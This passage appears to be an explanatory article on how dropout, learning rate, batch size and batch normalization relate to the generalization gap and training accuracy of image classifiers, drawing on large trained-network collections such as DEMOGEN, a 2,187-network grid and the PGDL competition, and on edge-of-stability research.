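# How dropout, learning rate, batch size and batch normalization relate to the generalization gap and training accuracy of image classifiers

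## The generalization gap, training accuracy and the four hyperparameters

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels. They also want it to label new pictures correctly. It nearly always does somewhat worse on those, and the difference is called the generalization gap.

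Hyperparameters are settings that are chosen before training and that training itself does not change. The four that matter most for this subject are the learning rate, the batch size, the dropout rate, and whether batch normalization is used. The question is which values of these four go with a small generalization gap, and what training accuracy goes with those values.

Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more dropout are each expected to go with a smaller generalization gap, up to some limit. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) recorded this expectation in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, for which they trained more than 10,000 networks. It is a decent first guess, but it isn't enough on its own, mainly because the gap is the difference between training and test performance, and a hyperparameter can change either one. A network with a small gap may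 have learned its task well or hardly at all. The settings also interact, so the effect of a larger batch depends on how the learning rate changes with it. In addition, papers use the phrase "generalization gap" for three different quantities.

### Two accuracies and the difference between them

Most of the studies use a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32×32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, so random guessing scores about 10% and 1% respectively. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of digits on house fronts. Mouton (2024) explains in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that such small images are usually used because they are real photographs but don't require enormous computing power. Low computing requirements matter a lot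 when a study needs thousands of networks.

Training accuracy is the share of the training images that the finished network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share among held-out images from the same source, which played no part in training. (How a network copes with pictures from a different source, or with pictures that someone has altered to fool it, is a separate matter.) The gap, in percentage points, is

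gap = training accuracy − test accuracy

which rearranges to

test accuracy = training accuracy − gap

A network can have a small generalization gap because it does about equally badly on training and test images. If one network gets 62% of its training images and 61% of the test images right, and another gets 100% and 88%, their gaps are 1 point and 12 points. Ranking them by gap favors the first, although it mislabels 39 of every 100 new images and the second mislabels 12.

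A small generalization gap can accompany poor accuracy. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several configurations. Seven used random batches of 32 to 2,048 images for each weight update and reached 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies between 83.3% and 85.5%. An eighth used its whole training set, a subset of 5,000 images, for every update and reached only 36.7% training accuracy and 32.7% test accuracy. Its gap of about 4 points was by far the smallest in the comparison, but it was also by far the worst classifier. Johannsen takes this failure as evidence that the randomness of small batches is essential. The evidence is weak, because the run had a tenth of the data and made only 80 updates, one per pass, against roughly 125,000 for the runs with batches of 32. Undertraining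 would explain the failure just as well.

The other seven configurations don't have this problem. Their training accuracy is always 100%, so test accuracy is 100 minus the gap, and ranking networks by gap is the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues arranged for this by training each network until its cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training lowers, fell to 0.01, and discarding networks that could not reach that value. Nearly all the remaining networks classify more than 99% of their training images correctly.

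By contrast, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in the earlier *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, wanted a collection of networks with a wide spread of gaps but found small gaps hard to produce in standard settings. So they trained some networks with a heavy penalty on large weights, which shrinks the gap by lowering training accuracy. A small gap in that collection may therefore be a sign of a worse network. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) treats a lower gap as a sign of a better network on the assumption that training accuracies are generally high, which is the right condition.

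### What the hyperparameters set

Nearly all of these networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative. SGD picks a random batch of training images, works out how the loss on them would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w_new = w_old − η × (1/B) × Σ ∇ℓ_i(w_old)

Here w stands for all the weights, ℓ_i is the loss on image i, ∇ℓ_i is its gradient (the direction of steepest increase), and the sum runs over the B images in the batch. Each update is called a step, and a pass through all the training images is called an epoch. Popular variants such as momentum, Adam and RMSProp also use gradients from earlier steps, but η and B remain.

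The learning rate η is the factor that turns a gradient into a change of weights. Training becomes unstable if it is too high, and the weights hardly move if it is too low. Most training runs lower it at set points, so the learning rate reported in a comparison is usually the starting value. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, for example, started SGD with momentum at 0.1, 0.032 or 0.01 and cut the rate tenfold after 60,000 steps and again after 90,000.

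Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put the usual range of the batch size B at 32 to 512 images. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient over the whole training set and means fewer steps per epoch. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 391 steps with a batch of 128 and 10 with a batch of 5,000.

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at every training step and rescales the rest. The dropout rate is the probability that an output is set to zero, commonly between 0 and 0.5. The trained network runs without dropout.

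Batch normalization computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal signal x over the current batch, then replaces x with γ(x − μ)/σ + β. The network learns the scale γ and shift β along with its other weights. During training, the network's output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch, which links batch normalization to batch size. After training, running averages replace the batch mean and standard deviation.

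Every study also fixes or varies two other settings, weight decay and data augmentation. Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights. Data augmentation randomly crops or mirrors the training images or changes their brightness, so the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice.

### Why the recorded training accuracy is too low

The running accuracy that training software usually prints tends to understate how well the finished network fits its training images, so a generalization gap computed from it tends to be too small. The developers of Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, give two reasons why the training loss it displays can be well above the test loss, and both also lower the displayed accuracy. First, dropout is active while the software records the training figure and inactive at test time. Second, the training figure is an average over a whole epoch, during which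 the weights were still improving, whereas the test figure comes from the weights at the end of the epoch.

Augmentation adds a third reason, since the recorded figure is measured on the altered images, which are harder. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) followed a network on CIFAR-100 under two aggressive kinds of augmentation, one of them Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The loss on the augmented images stayed well above the loss on the original ones. With such methods, the recorded training loss can even end up higher than the test loss, making the loss gap negative. He and colleagues argue that test performance depends on how well the network fits the original images.

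The size of this error varies between networks, which can distort comparisons. For example, a network with heavy dropout might record 93% training accuracy in its last epoch, but score 99% on the plain training images with dropout off and 90% on the test images. Its generalization gap is 9 points, but the recorded figure would give 3. The error would be much smaller for a network without dropout, so a researcher who used recorded figures throughout would find that dropout shrinks the gap even if it didn't. One extra pass over the unaltered training images with the finished network avoids this error.

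### Three quantities under one name

Studies that compare many classifiers usually define the generalization gap as a difference in accuracy. Theoretical work often uses a difference in loss, which is better called the "loss gap". Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, define the gap as test loss minus training loss, as does *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020). The order is reversed for accuracy, training minus test, because high accuracy is good and high loss is bad.

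The loss gap and the accuracy gap usually move together, but they need not. Cross-entropy on a single image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network misclassifies an image with p = 0.4, the loss is about 0.9; with p = 0.001, it is about 6.9. Accuracy counts one mistake in both cases, so a network that is overconfident when it errs can have a large loss gap and an ordinary accuracy gap. Training loss can also keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%. Based on experiments with different batch sizes, *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recommends comparing training losses, because final training accuracies can mislead. In those experiments, small-batch runs generally reached lower training losses than large-batch runs.

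The third usage of "generalization gap" causes the most confusion. Keskar and colleagues use the phrase for the drop in test accuracy when the same network is trained with a very large batch instead of a small one, and they state that the difference between training and test accuracy is not their subject. "Large-batch penalty" describes this drop better. One of their CIFAR-10 networks reached 99.99% training accuracy with batches of both 256 and 5,000, but its test accuracy fell from 89.24% with the smaller batch to 87.26% with the larger. Because training accuracy was the same, this penalty of about 2 points equals the growth of the gap between training and test accuracy, from 10.75 to 12.73 points. The two amounts differ when training accuracy changes. A CIFAR-100 network lost 5.27 points of test accuracy while its gap grew by 5.74, because the large-batch version fitted its training images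 slightly better.

In the subtitle of *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017), "closing the generalization gap" means that large-batch networks caught up with small-batch ones on held-out images. Both kinds of network can still do much worse on those images than on the ones they trained on.

### Perfect training accuracy on meaningless labels

A small gap can hide a poor fit, and a perfect fit does not show how large the gap is. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) demonstrated this by training standard image classifiers with the label of every training image replaced by a random one and the hyperparameters unchanged. The images then had no relation to their labels, so the classifiers could fit them only by memorizing the labels.

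A small Inception network with about 1.6 million weights, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%. The generalization gap was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true labels. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed at 100% and the gap grew steadily with the share of scrambled labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

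*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was surprising. Classical theory ties a small gap to a simple class of models. With random labels, test accuracy stays at chance, so a small gap would require training accuracy near chance too. Training accuracy instead reached 100%, so an inability to memorize cannot be what keeps the gap at 14 points on the true labels.

Explicit regularization, such as weight decay, dropout and augmentation, cannot by itself explain a small generalization gap. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels, although AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. On the true labels, the small Inception network already reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping, and adding both raised it to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues concluded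 that such regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap.

The same network with the same hyperparameters can have a generalization gap of 14 points or 90 depending on its labels, so the learning rate or dropout rate alone does not determine the gap. Any relationship between a hyperparameter and the gap is specific to a dataset and a family of networks, and researchers can look for one only by keeping both fixed while they vary the hyperparameters.

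## What three collections of trained classifiers show

A grid is a set of networks that covers every combination of the chosen hyperparameter values, usually for one dataset and one type of network. Researchers at Google and collaborators elsewhere have published three large collections built this way: DEMOGEN (2018), a grid of 2,187 networks (2019), and the networks used in the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition (2020).

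The 2019 grid provides the clearest evidence. When two of its networks differed only in dropout, the one with more dropout nearly always had the smaller generalization gap. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch went with a smaller gap in more than four out of five comparisons. All of the networks use batch normalization, so the grid provides no evidence about it.

All three groups of researchers mainly wanted to test complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network and its training images to predict the generalization gap without test images. Testing a measure takes many networks with very different gaps, and changing the hyperparameters is an easy way to get them. The evidence about the hyperparameters themselves is a by-product, so its coverage is patchy.

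### DEMOGEN: 756 networks

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues assembled DEMOGEN (short for "deep model generalization") from three grids. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* (Jiang, 2019) announced the release of all 756 networks for reuse.

One grid has 216 plain convolutional networks with nine layers, trained on CIFAR-10. It covers every combination of three widths (192, 288 or 384 channels), three dropout rates (0, 0.2 or 0.5) and three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.005), with or without batch normalization and with or without augmented training images. The researchers trained each of the 108 combinations twice. Every run lasted 380 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a starting learning rate of 0.01, which fell tenfold every 100 epochs.

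The other two grids consist of 32-layer residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. There are 216 networks for CIFAR-10, with starting learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, and 324 for CIFAR-100, with 0.1 as a third option. Width, weight decay and augmentation also vary, and each combination has three runs. Because deep residual networks are hard to train without any normalization, the researchers compared batch normalization with group normalization, which takes its mean and standard deviation from one image at a time. The results therefore can't show what happens without normalization.

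In DEMOGEN, dropout varies only among the plain networks and learning rate varies only among the residual networks, so the collection can't show how the two interact. Batch size is 128 throughout, so its effect can't be measured either.

### The grid of 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues picked seven hyperparameters and three values for each, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 combinations:

- Batch size: 32, 64 or 128.
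- Dropout rate: 0, 0.25 or 0.5.
- Starting learning rate: 0.1, 0.032 or 0.01 for SGD with momentum, and 0.001, 0.00032 or 0.0001 for Adam and RMSProp.
- Weight decay: 0, 0.0001 or 0.0005, with 0.0003 as the highest value for RMSProp.
- Depth: 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers.
- Width: 192, 384 or 768 channels.
- Optimizer: SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp.

The researchers tuned the learning rates separately for each optimizer, so the values differ. "The same learning rate" under two optimizers therefore means the same position in each optimizer's list, such as the highest of the three.

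They put batch normalization in every network because they found it crucial for getting all of them to a low training loss. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it often could not reach the target loss of 0.01 and also tended to generalize better. A complexity measure that merely picked up the higher training loss would then have looked like a good predictor of generalization. The results therefore describe only networks trained on unaltered images, although random crops and flips are standard for CIFAR-10.

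### The PGDL competition

For the competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, entrants submitted code for a complexity measure, and the organizers ran it on networks that the entrants couldn't see. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes eight groups of networks, called tasks and numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Mouton counts 550 networks in all. Each task is a small grid with two or three values per hyperparameter, and together the tasks use six image datasets.

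PGDL covers more kinds of images than the other collections, including flowers, pets and clothing. It also has a much wider range of batch sizes, from 8 to 1,024. The largest batches are very large relative to some of the datasets. The flower task, for example, has only 2,040 training images, so an epoch with a batch size of 1,024 has two steps.

Every task varies the batch size, six vary dropout and four vary the learning rate. Only Tasks 6 and 8 vary all three. Tasks 4 and 5 share one list of settings, but only Task 4 has batch normalization, so the pair allows a comparison with and without it, though neither task uses dropout.

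| Collection | Networks | Dropout rate | Starting learning rate | Batch size | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMOGEN, plain networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0, 0.2, 0.5 | always 0.01 | always 128 | with and without |
| DEMOGEN, ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 216 | not varied | 0.01, 0.001 | always 128 | batch or group normalization |
| DEMOGEN, ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 324 | not varied | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | always 128 | batch or group normalization |
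| 2019 grid, CIFAR-10 | 2,187 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | three per optimizer | 32, 64, 128 | in every network |
| PGDL Task 1, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 0, 0.5 | always 0.001 | 8, 32, 512 | not varied |
| PGDL Task 2, SVHN | 54 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | always 0.01 | 32, 512, 1,024 | not varied |
| PGDL Tasks 4 and 5, CINIC-10 | 96 and 64 | none | 0.01, 0.001 | 32, 256 | in Task 4 only |
| PGDL Task 6, Oxford Flowers | 96 | 0, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.01 | 512, 1,024 | not varied |
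| PGDL Task 7, Oxford Pets | 48 | 0, 0.25 | always 0.1 | 512, 1,024 | not varied |
| PGDL Task 8, Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 0, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.001 | 32, 512 | not varied |
| PGDL Task 9, CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 0, 0.25 | always 0.01 | 32, 512 | not varied |

By these descriptions, no grid varies all four hyperparameters. The descriptions may be incomplete, because the organizers' lists of values give 64 combinations for Task 4 and 32 for Task 8, whereas Mouton counts 96 and 64 networks. The numbers match for the other six tasks.

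### Training accuracy in the three collections

The 2019 and PGDL networks fit their training images almost perfectly. Fewer than 5% of the 2019 networks missed the training target, and Mouton reports training accuracy of at least 99% for every PGDL network. The generalization gaps in a PGDL task can therefore be estimated from its test accuracies. On SVHN (Task 2), test accuracy ranges from 70.3% to 95.1%, so the gaps range from roughly 5 to 30 points. On Fashion-MNIST (Task 8), test accuracy ranges only from 90.4% to 93.6%.

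Jiang, Foret and colleagues report that two networks with the same architecture and regularization, both at 100% training accuracy, could differ by as much as 20 points in test accuracy depending on the optimizer, learning rate and batch size. They chose these types of network partly because their generalization gaps are often large, so other types may be less sensitive to these settings.

DEMOGEN's networks trained for a set number of epochs, whatever their loss, and many did not fit their training data. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues give these ranges:

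| DEMOGEN grid | Test accuracy | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain networks, CIFAR-10 | 60% to 90.5% | 1 to 35 points |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 83% to 93.5% | 6 to 13.5 points |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 12% to 73% | 1 to 75 points |

The ranges alone show that the networks with the smallest gaps fit their training images poorly. No plain network exceeded 90.5% test accuracy, so the one with a 1-point gap had a training accuracy of at most 91.5%. On CIFAR-100, the network with a 1-point gap had a training accuracy of at most 74%. The CIFAR-100 network with the lowest test accuracy, 12%, can't have fit its training images perfectly, because its gap would then have been 88 points and the largest gap was 75.

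Heavy weight decay causes some of these small gaps. The strongest setting for the residual networks, 0.02, is 40 times the highest value in the 2019 grid. A ranking of DEMOGEN's networks by gap is therefore poor evidence about any hyperparameter unless it includes their training accuracies.

Two details can mislead people who reuse DEMOGEN. Mouton gives the range of 60% to 90.5% as training accuracy, but the original paper and Jiang's announcement both give it as test accuracy. The original paper also mentions networks trained with 20% of the labels corrupted. These may not be among the 216 plain networks, because the listed settings already account for all 216, and the one example with corrupted labels has a test accuracy of 55.2%, below the stated range.

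### Kendall's tau and the controlled rank correlation

Kendall's tau is a score for how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of networks and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

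Suppose three networks differ only in batch size, and their generalization gaps are 11 points with a batch size of 32, 14 points with 64, and 13 points with 128. Smaller batches are expected to give smaller gaps, so the gap should increase from 32 to 64 to 128.

- 32 against 64: 11 is less than 14, as expected, which counts +1.
- 32 against 128: 11 is less than 13, as expected, which counts +1.
- 64 against 128: 14 is more than 13, against the expectation, which counts −1.

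The sum is 1 and there are three pairs, so tau = 1/3. In general, if a share p of the pairs is in the expected order and the rest are in the opposite order, then tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + tau)/2. Here p = (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, which matches the two of three pairs in the expected order.

Computing tau over all 2,187 networks at once would mix the effects of seven hyperparameters. A deep network with a large batch can easily have a smaller gap than a shallow one with a small batch, so we can learn little about batch size by comparing them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore controlled for the other hyperparameters. For batch size, they sorted the networks into 3^6 = 729 groups of three that differ only in batch size, computed tau within each group, and averaged the results.

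The researchers illustrate the difference with an imaginary complexity measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. On their networks, its ordinary tau would be 0.362, which looks respectable. Its controlled score, averaged over all seven hyperparameters, would be only 0.11, because it is useless for the six other than depth.

### How often the expected direction held

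Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues used this controlled score to check the expected direction for each hyperparameter, which they call the canonical ordering.

| Hyperparameter | Expected to go with a smaller gap | Score on CIFAR-10 | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | higher rate | 0.969 | 98% |
| Depth | more layers | 0.909 | 95% |
| Weight decay | stronger | 0.735 | 87% |
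| Learning rate | higher | 0.733 | 87% |
| Batch size | smaller | 0.652 | 83% |
| Width | more channels | 0.171 | 59% |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, then Adam, then RMSProp | −0.055 | 47% |

The 729 groups of three contain 2,187 pairs for each hyperparameter. If every run had succeeded, about 34 of these pairs would be in the wrong order for dropout, about 290 for the learning rate and about 380 for batch size. One wrong pair lowers a group's tau from 1 to 1/3, so dropout's score of 0.969 means that at least 95% of its groups were in perfect order, ignoring ties. The same calculation for batch size gives a minimum of only about 48%.

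Width and the choice of optimizer show little or no consistent relation to the gap. The expected order is right 59% of the time for width and slightly less than half the time for the optimizer. On these networks, SGD doesn't consistently generalize better than Adam, although practitioners widely believe it does.

The batch-size score is 0.652 in the main results but −0.652 in the paper's appendix. A negative score would mean that larger batches gave smaller gaps. The positive score is almost certainly right, and another of the paper's results supports it. Networks with small batches generally need more steps to bring their training loss down to 0.1, and among networks that differ only in batch size, the one that took more steps had the smaller gap in 83% of pairs. The minus sign probably appears because the appendix ranks all hyperparameters from high to low, including batch size, for which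 the expected direction is the opposite.

Each score is an average over all the other settings, so the learning rate's 87% doesn't show whether the rule works equally well everywhere or nearly always holds with one optimizer and often fails with another. The scores cover only a tenfold change in learning rate and a fourfold change in batch size. Batches of several thousand images are well outside that range.

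### How large the differences are

A hyperparameter can shift the gap in the same direction every time, but only slightly. Tau depends only on how the networks are ranked, so a pair whose gaps differ by 0.1 points counts as much as a pair whose gaps differ by 10 points.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues included a second reference score, which they call an oracle because it starts from the true gaps. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (2 percentage points) to each network's true gap, then scored the noisy gaps against the true ones. The noise often reverses the order of two networks whose gaps are close, but rarely does so when the gaps are far apart. A high oracle score for a hyperparameter therefore means that changing it moves the gap a lot compared with 2 points.

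The oracle scored 0.657 on dropout, 0.536 on learning rate and 0.380 on batch size, which correspond to 83%, 77% and 69% of pairs in the right order. These can be turned into rough sizes. If the gaps of two networks differ by d, noise with standard deviation σ leaves them in the right order with probability

Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both gaps have noise. If all pairs differed by the same amount, the scores would imply differences of about 2.7 points for dropout, 2.1 for learning rate and 1.4 for batch size. Real pairs differ by varying amounts, which makes the true averages somewhat larger, but the scale is about right.

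The differences between batch sizes are small compared with the noise of 2 points, even though they go in the expected direction in 83% of pairs. Dropout has a larger and more consistent effect. Its direction is close to certain, but its typical size is still only a few points, in a collection where the generalization gaps vary widely.

The oracle scored 0.374 on the optimizer, almost the same as on batch size, so switching the optimizer changed the gap by about as much as switching the batch size did, but the expected order didn't predict the direction of the change. Some of that variation must be chance, because two training runs with identical settings and different random starting weights also end up with different gaps. Chance probably also accounts for part of the 17% of batch size pairs that are in the wrong order.

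Small differences in how well the networks fit their training data could also distort the comparison. The stopping rule does not remove these differences entirely, because the researchers estimated the training loss from 100 random batches instead of the full training set, so the final losses scatter around 0.01. Among networks that differ only in dropout, the one with the smaller gap had the higher final training loss in about 70% of pairs, so more dropout tended to go with a slightly worse fit. But nearly all the networks are above 99% training accuracy, so differences in fit can account for about 1 point of gap at most, and the dropout differences are larger than that. Among networks that differ only in batch size, the one with the smaller gap had the lower training loss in 72% of pairs, so a poorer fit does not explain why small batches have smaller gaps in this grid.

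### Repeats and a second dataset

The researchers trained the whole grid five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. The scores hardly changed between repeats. The five-run averages are 0.975 for dropout, 0.742 for learning rate and 0.668 for batch size (with the sign corrected), with standard deviations between runs of 0.004, 0.007 and 0.011. The averages over hundreds of groups are therefore stable, but the order of any one pair of networks could still change between runs.

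The directions held on SVHN too:

| Hyperparameter | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, SVHN | Noisy oracle, CIFAR-10 | Noisy oracle, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.657 | 0.410 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.536 | 0.296 |
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.673 | 0.380 | 0.241 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.174 |
| Optimizer | −0.055 | −0.103 | 0.374 | 0.189 |

The oracle scores are much lower on SVHN, so the generalization gaps lie closer together. By the same conversion as before, the typical differences are about 1.5 points for dropout, 1.1 for learning rate and 0.9 for batch size, a little over half as large as on CIFAR-10. More dropout should help on both datasets, but by different amounts. The weak relation with width nearly vanishes on SVHN.

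Both datasets contain small images in 10 classes, and all the networks come from one convolutional family. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that their architectures are small and unlike those used in production. The second dataset makes the directions of these relationships more credible for this kind of network, but it adds little evidence about other kinds.

### Later sweeps

Later researchers have mostly used such collections to judge complexity measures, and they tend to vary fewer of the four hyperparameters. For *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021), Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues trained 6,720 configurations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times as many as the 2019 grid. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, width and optimizer, but kept the batch size at 256 and used batch normalization throughout. They trained every network for 70 epochs, so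 training accuracy can differ between networks, as in DEMOGEN. They also saved each network after every epoch, so others can follow the gap during training.

Recent sweeps have returned to networks that fit their training data. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025) varied the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.1, the batch size between 32 and 512, and the weight decay, and discarded every network with more than 1% training error. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) varied learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, with at least 48 networks per setting. It kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, applying the 2019 target as a filter after training. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reused the controlled correlation on CIFAR-10,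 on the grounds that large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate a single score over all networks.

These three sweeps rank complexity measures, and the 2019 scores still appear to be the most direct test of the hyperparameters themselves. A smaller sweep by Johannsen reports the gap for each batch size at 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap grew from 14.48 points at a batch size of 32 to 15.72 at 512, though it was nearly the same at 128 (15.28) and 256 (15.26). The 2019 grid also shows a modest increase with batch size. Johannsen raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.04 along with the batch size, so the increase is the combined effect of both changes.

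## Learning rate

In the 2019 grid, a higher starting learning rate went with a smaller generalization gap in 87% of pairs, but the grid covers only a tenfold range of tuned rates. Over a wider range, the relation changes. At very low rates, networks usually still fit the training images but tend to have a large gap. Raising the rate shrinks the gap while training accuracy stays near 100%. Above a certain rate, the network can no longer fit its training images, so training accuracy falls too, and a small gap no longer indicates a good classifier.

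### From too low to too high

In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) mapped this curve by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each of many fixed learning rates. Normalization layers cancel any rescaling of the weights, so a step of a given size changes a network with large weights less than one with small weights. The effective learning rate would therefore drift as the weights grew or shrank, so the researchers held the overall size of the weights constant.

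One study sorted learning rates into three ranges. At low rates, the training loss falls close to its minimum and the network reaches about 100% training accuracy. In this range, test accuracy rose steadily with the learning rate, so the generalization gap must have shrunk by about the same amount. At medium rates, the training loss stops falling and fluctuates above zero. At very high rates, training fails and the network guesses at random, so it scores about 10% on both training and test images and its gap is close to zero.

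The convergence threshold is the learning rate that separates the low range from the medium one. A network trained at a constant rate above it never fits its training images properly. But in practice people start with a high rate and lower it later, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues also continued each run at a low rate that let the network converge.

| Starting rate | Training accuracy at that rate | Result after continuing at a low rate |
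|---|---|---|
| Well below the threshold | about 100% | hardly any change |
| Just below the threshold | about 100%, with better test accuracy | hardly any change |
| Just above the threshold | below 100% | best test accuracy of all |
| Far above the threshold | lower still | the advantage shrinks or disappears |
| So high that training fails | about 10% | sometimes better than a low rate from the start |

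Networks that started with a learning rate just above the threshold reached higher test accuracy than those trained at any constant rate below it. Because these runs converge when continued at a lower rate, most of the gain must come from a smaller generalization gap. The choice of lower rate made almost no difference to these networks, but it mattered a lot for those that had started far above the threshold.

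The result at the bottom of the table is odd, because a network that has learned nothing should be no better than a newly initialized one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that the failed phase leaves some groups of weights much smaller than others, and that these smaller groups then have a higher effective learning rate.

The best starting rates were also just above the threshold in a more ordinary setup with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. The best networks reached about 95% test accuracy, as good as with a standard schedule. With augmentation, the networks could not converge completely even at low rates, which blurred the threshold. A small generalization gap at low rates may therefore partly reflect a poor fit to the training data. The paper reports that its main conclusions also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and for a small vision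 transformer, which has a very different architecture from a convolutional network.

### The stability limit

Why would a network fail to converge above some rate? The simplest case has a single weight w and the loss

L(w) = ½ λ w²

where λ is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as w moves. The minimum is at w = 0 and the slope is λw. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

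w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ) w

so every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηλ < 2, or

λ < 2/η

On a quadratic loss, each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − η × curvature, where η is the learning rate. The steps converge only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1 and 200 for η = 0.01. If the curvature is 50, a rate of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.5, so each step halves the distance to the minimum. A rate of 0.1 gives a factor of −4, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands four times as far away on the other side.

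A network has millions of weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Near a minimum, the same rule applies to each of the main directions with its own curvature λ, so training is stable only if it is stable in the direction with the largest λ. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In research on this limit, the largest eigenvalue is called the "sharpness".

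Momentum raises the limit. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the corresponding rule for gradient descent with momentum β, in which each step also depends on the one before:

w_new = (1 + β − ηλ) w − β w_previous

Gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum β and learning rate η is stable along a direction of curvature λ as long as λ < 2(1 + β)/η. With the common choice β = 0.9, the limit on λ is 38 for η = 0.1 and 380 for η = 0.01. Momentum does not change the tenfold ratio between these limits.

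### Training at the edge of stability

In the example with one weight, the curvature is fixed, but in a neural network it changes as the weights move. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) summarizes a 2021 finding by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who trained networks on the full training set at a fixed learning rate η. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, rose until it reached the limit of 2/η and then stayed there. The training loss began to jump up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability and observed it across several architectures, datasets and loss functions.

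*Product-Stability* (2026) reports that work from 2023 attributes the plateau partly to the third-order term of the loss, which describes how curvature changes from place to place. In this explanation, when sharpness exceeds the limit, the weights bounce back and forth along the steepest direction. The bouncing pushes them toward places where the loss is less curved, so sharpness drops and the bouncing dies down.

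Higher learning rates may go with smaller generalization gaps because they rule out some sharp solutions. Plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 can't settle at a solution with a sharpness of 50, but at 0.01 it can. If the sharp solutions tend to generalize worse, networks trained at higher rates will have smaller gaps on average. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) notes that large rates find flatter solutions and that these often generalize better, but also that other researchers dispute a general link between flatness and generalization.

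Even if sharp solutions do generalize worse, the argument has several weak points:

- The limit of 2/η holds for training on the full dataset. With random batches, according to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the quantity that settles at 2/η is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, measured along that batch's gradient. The sharpness of the full training loss stays below the limit, so 2/η doesn't predict it exactly.
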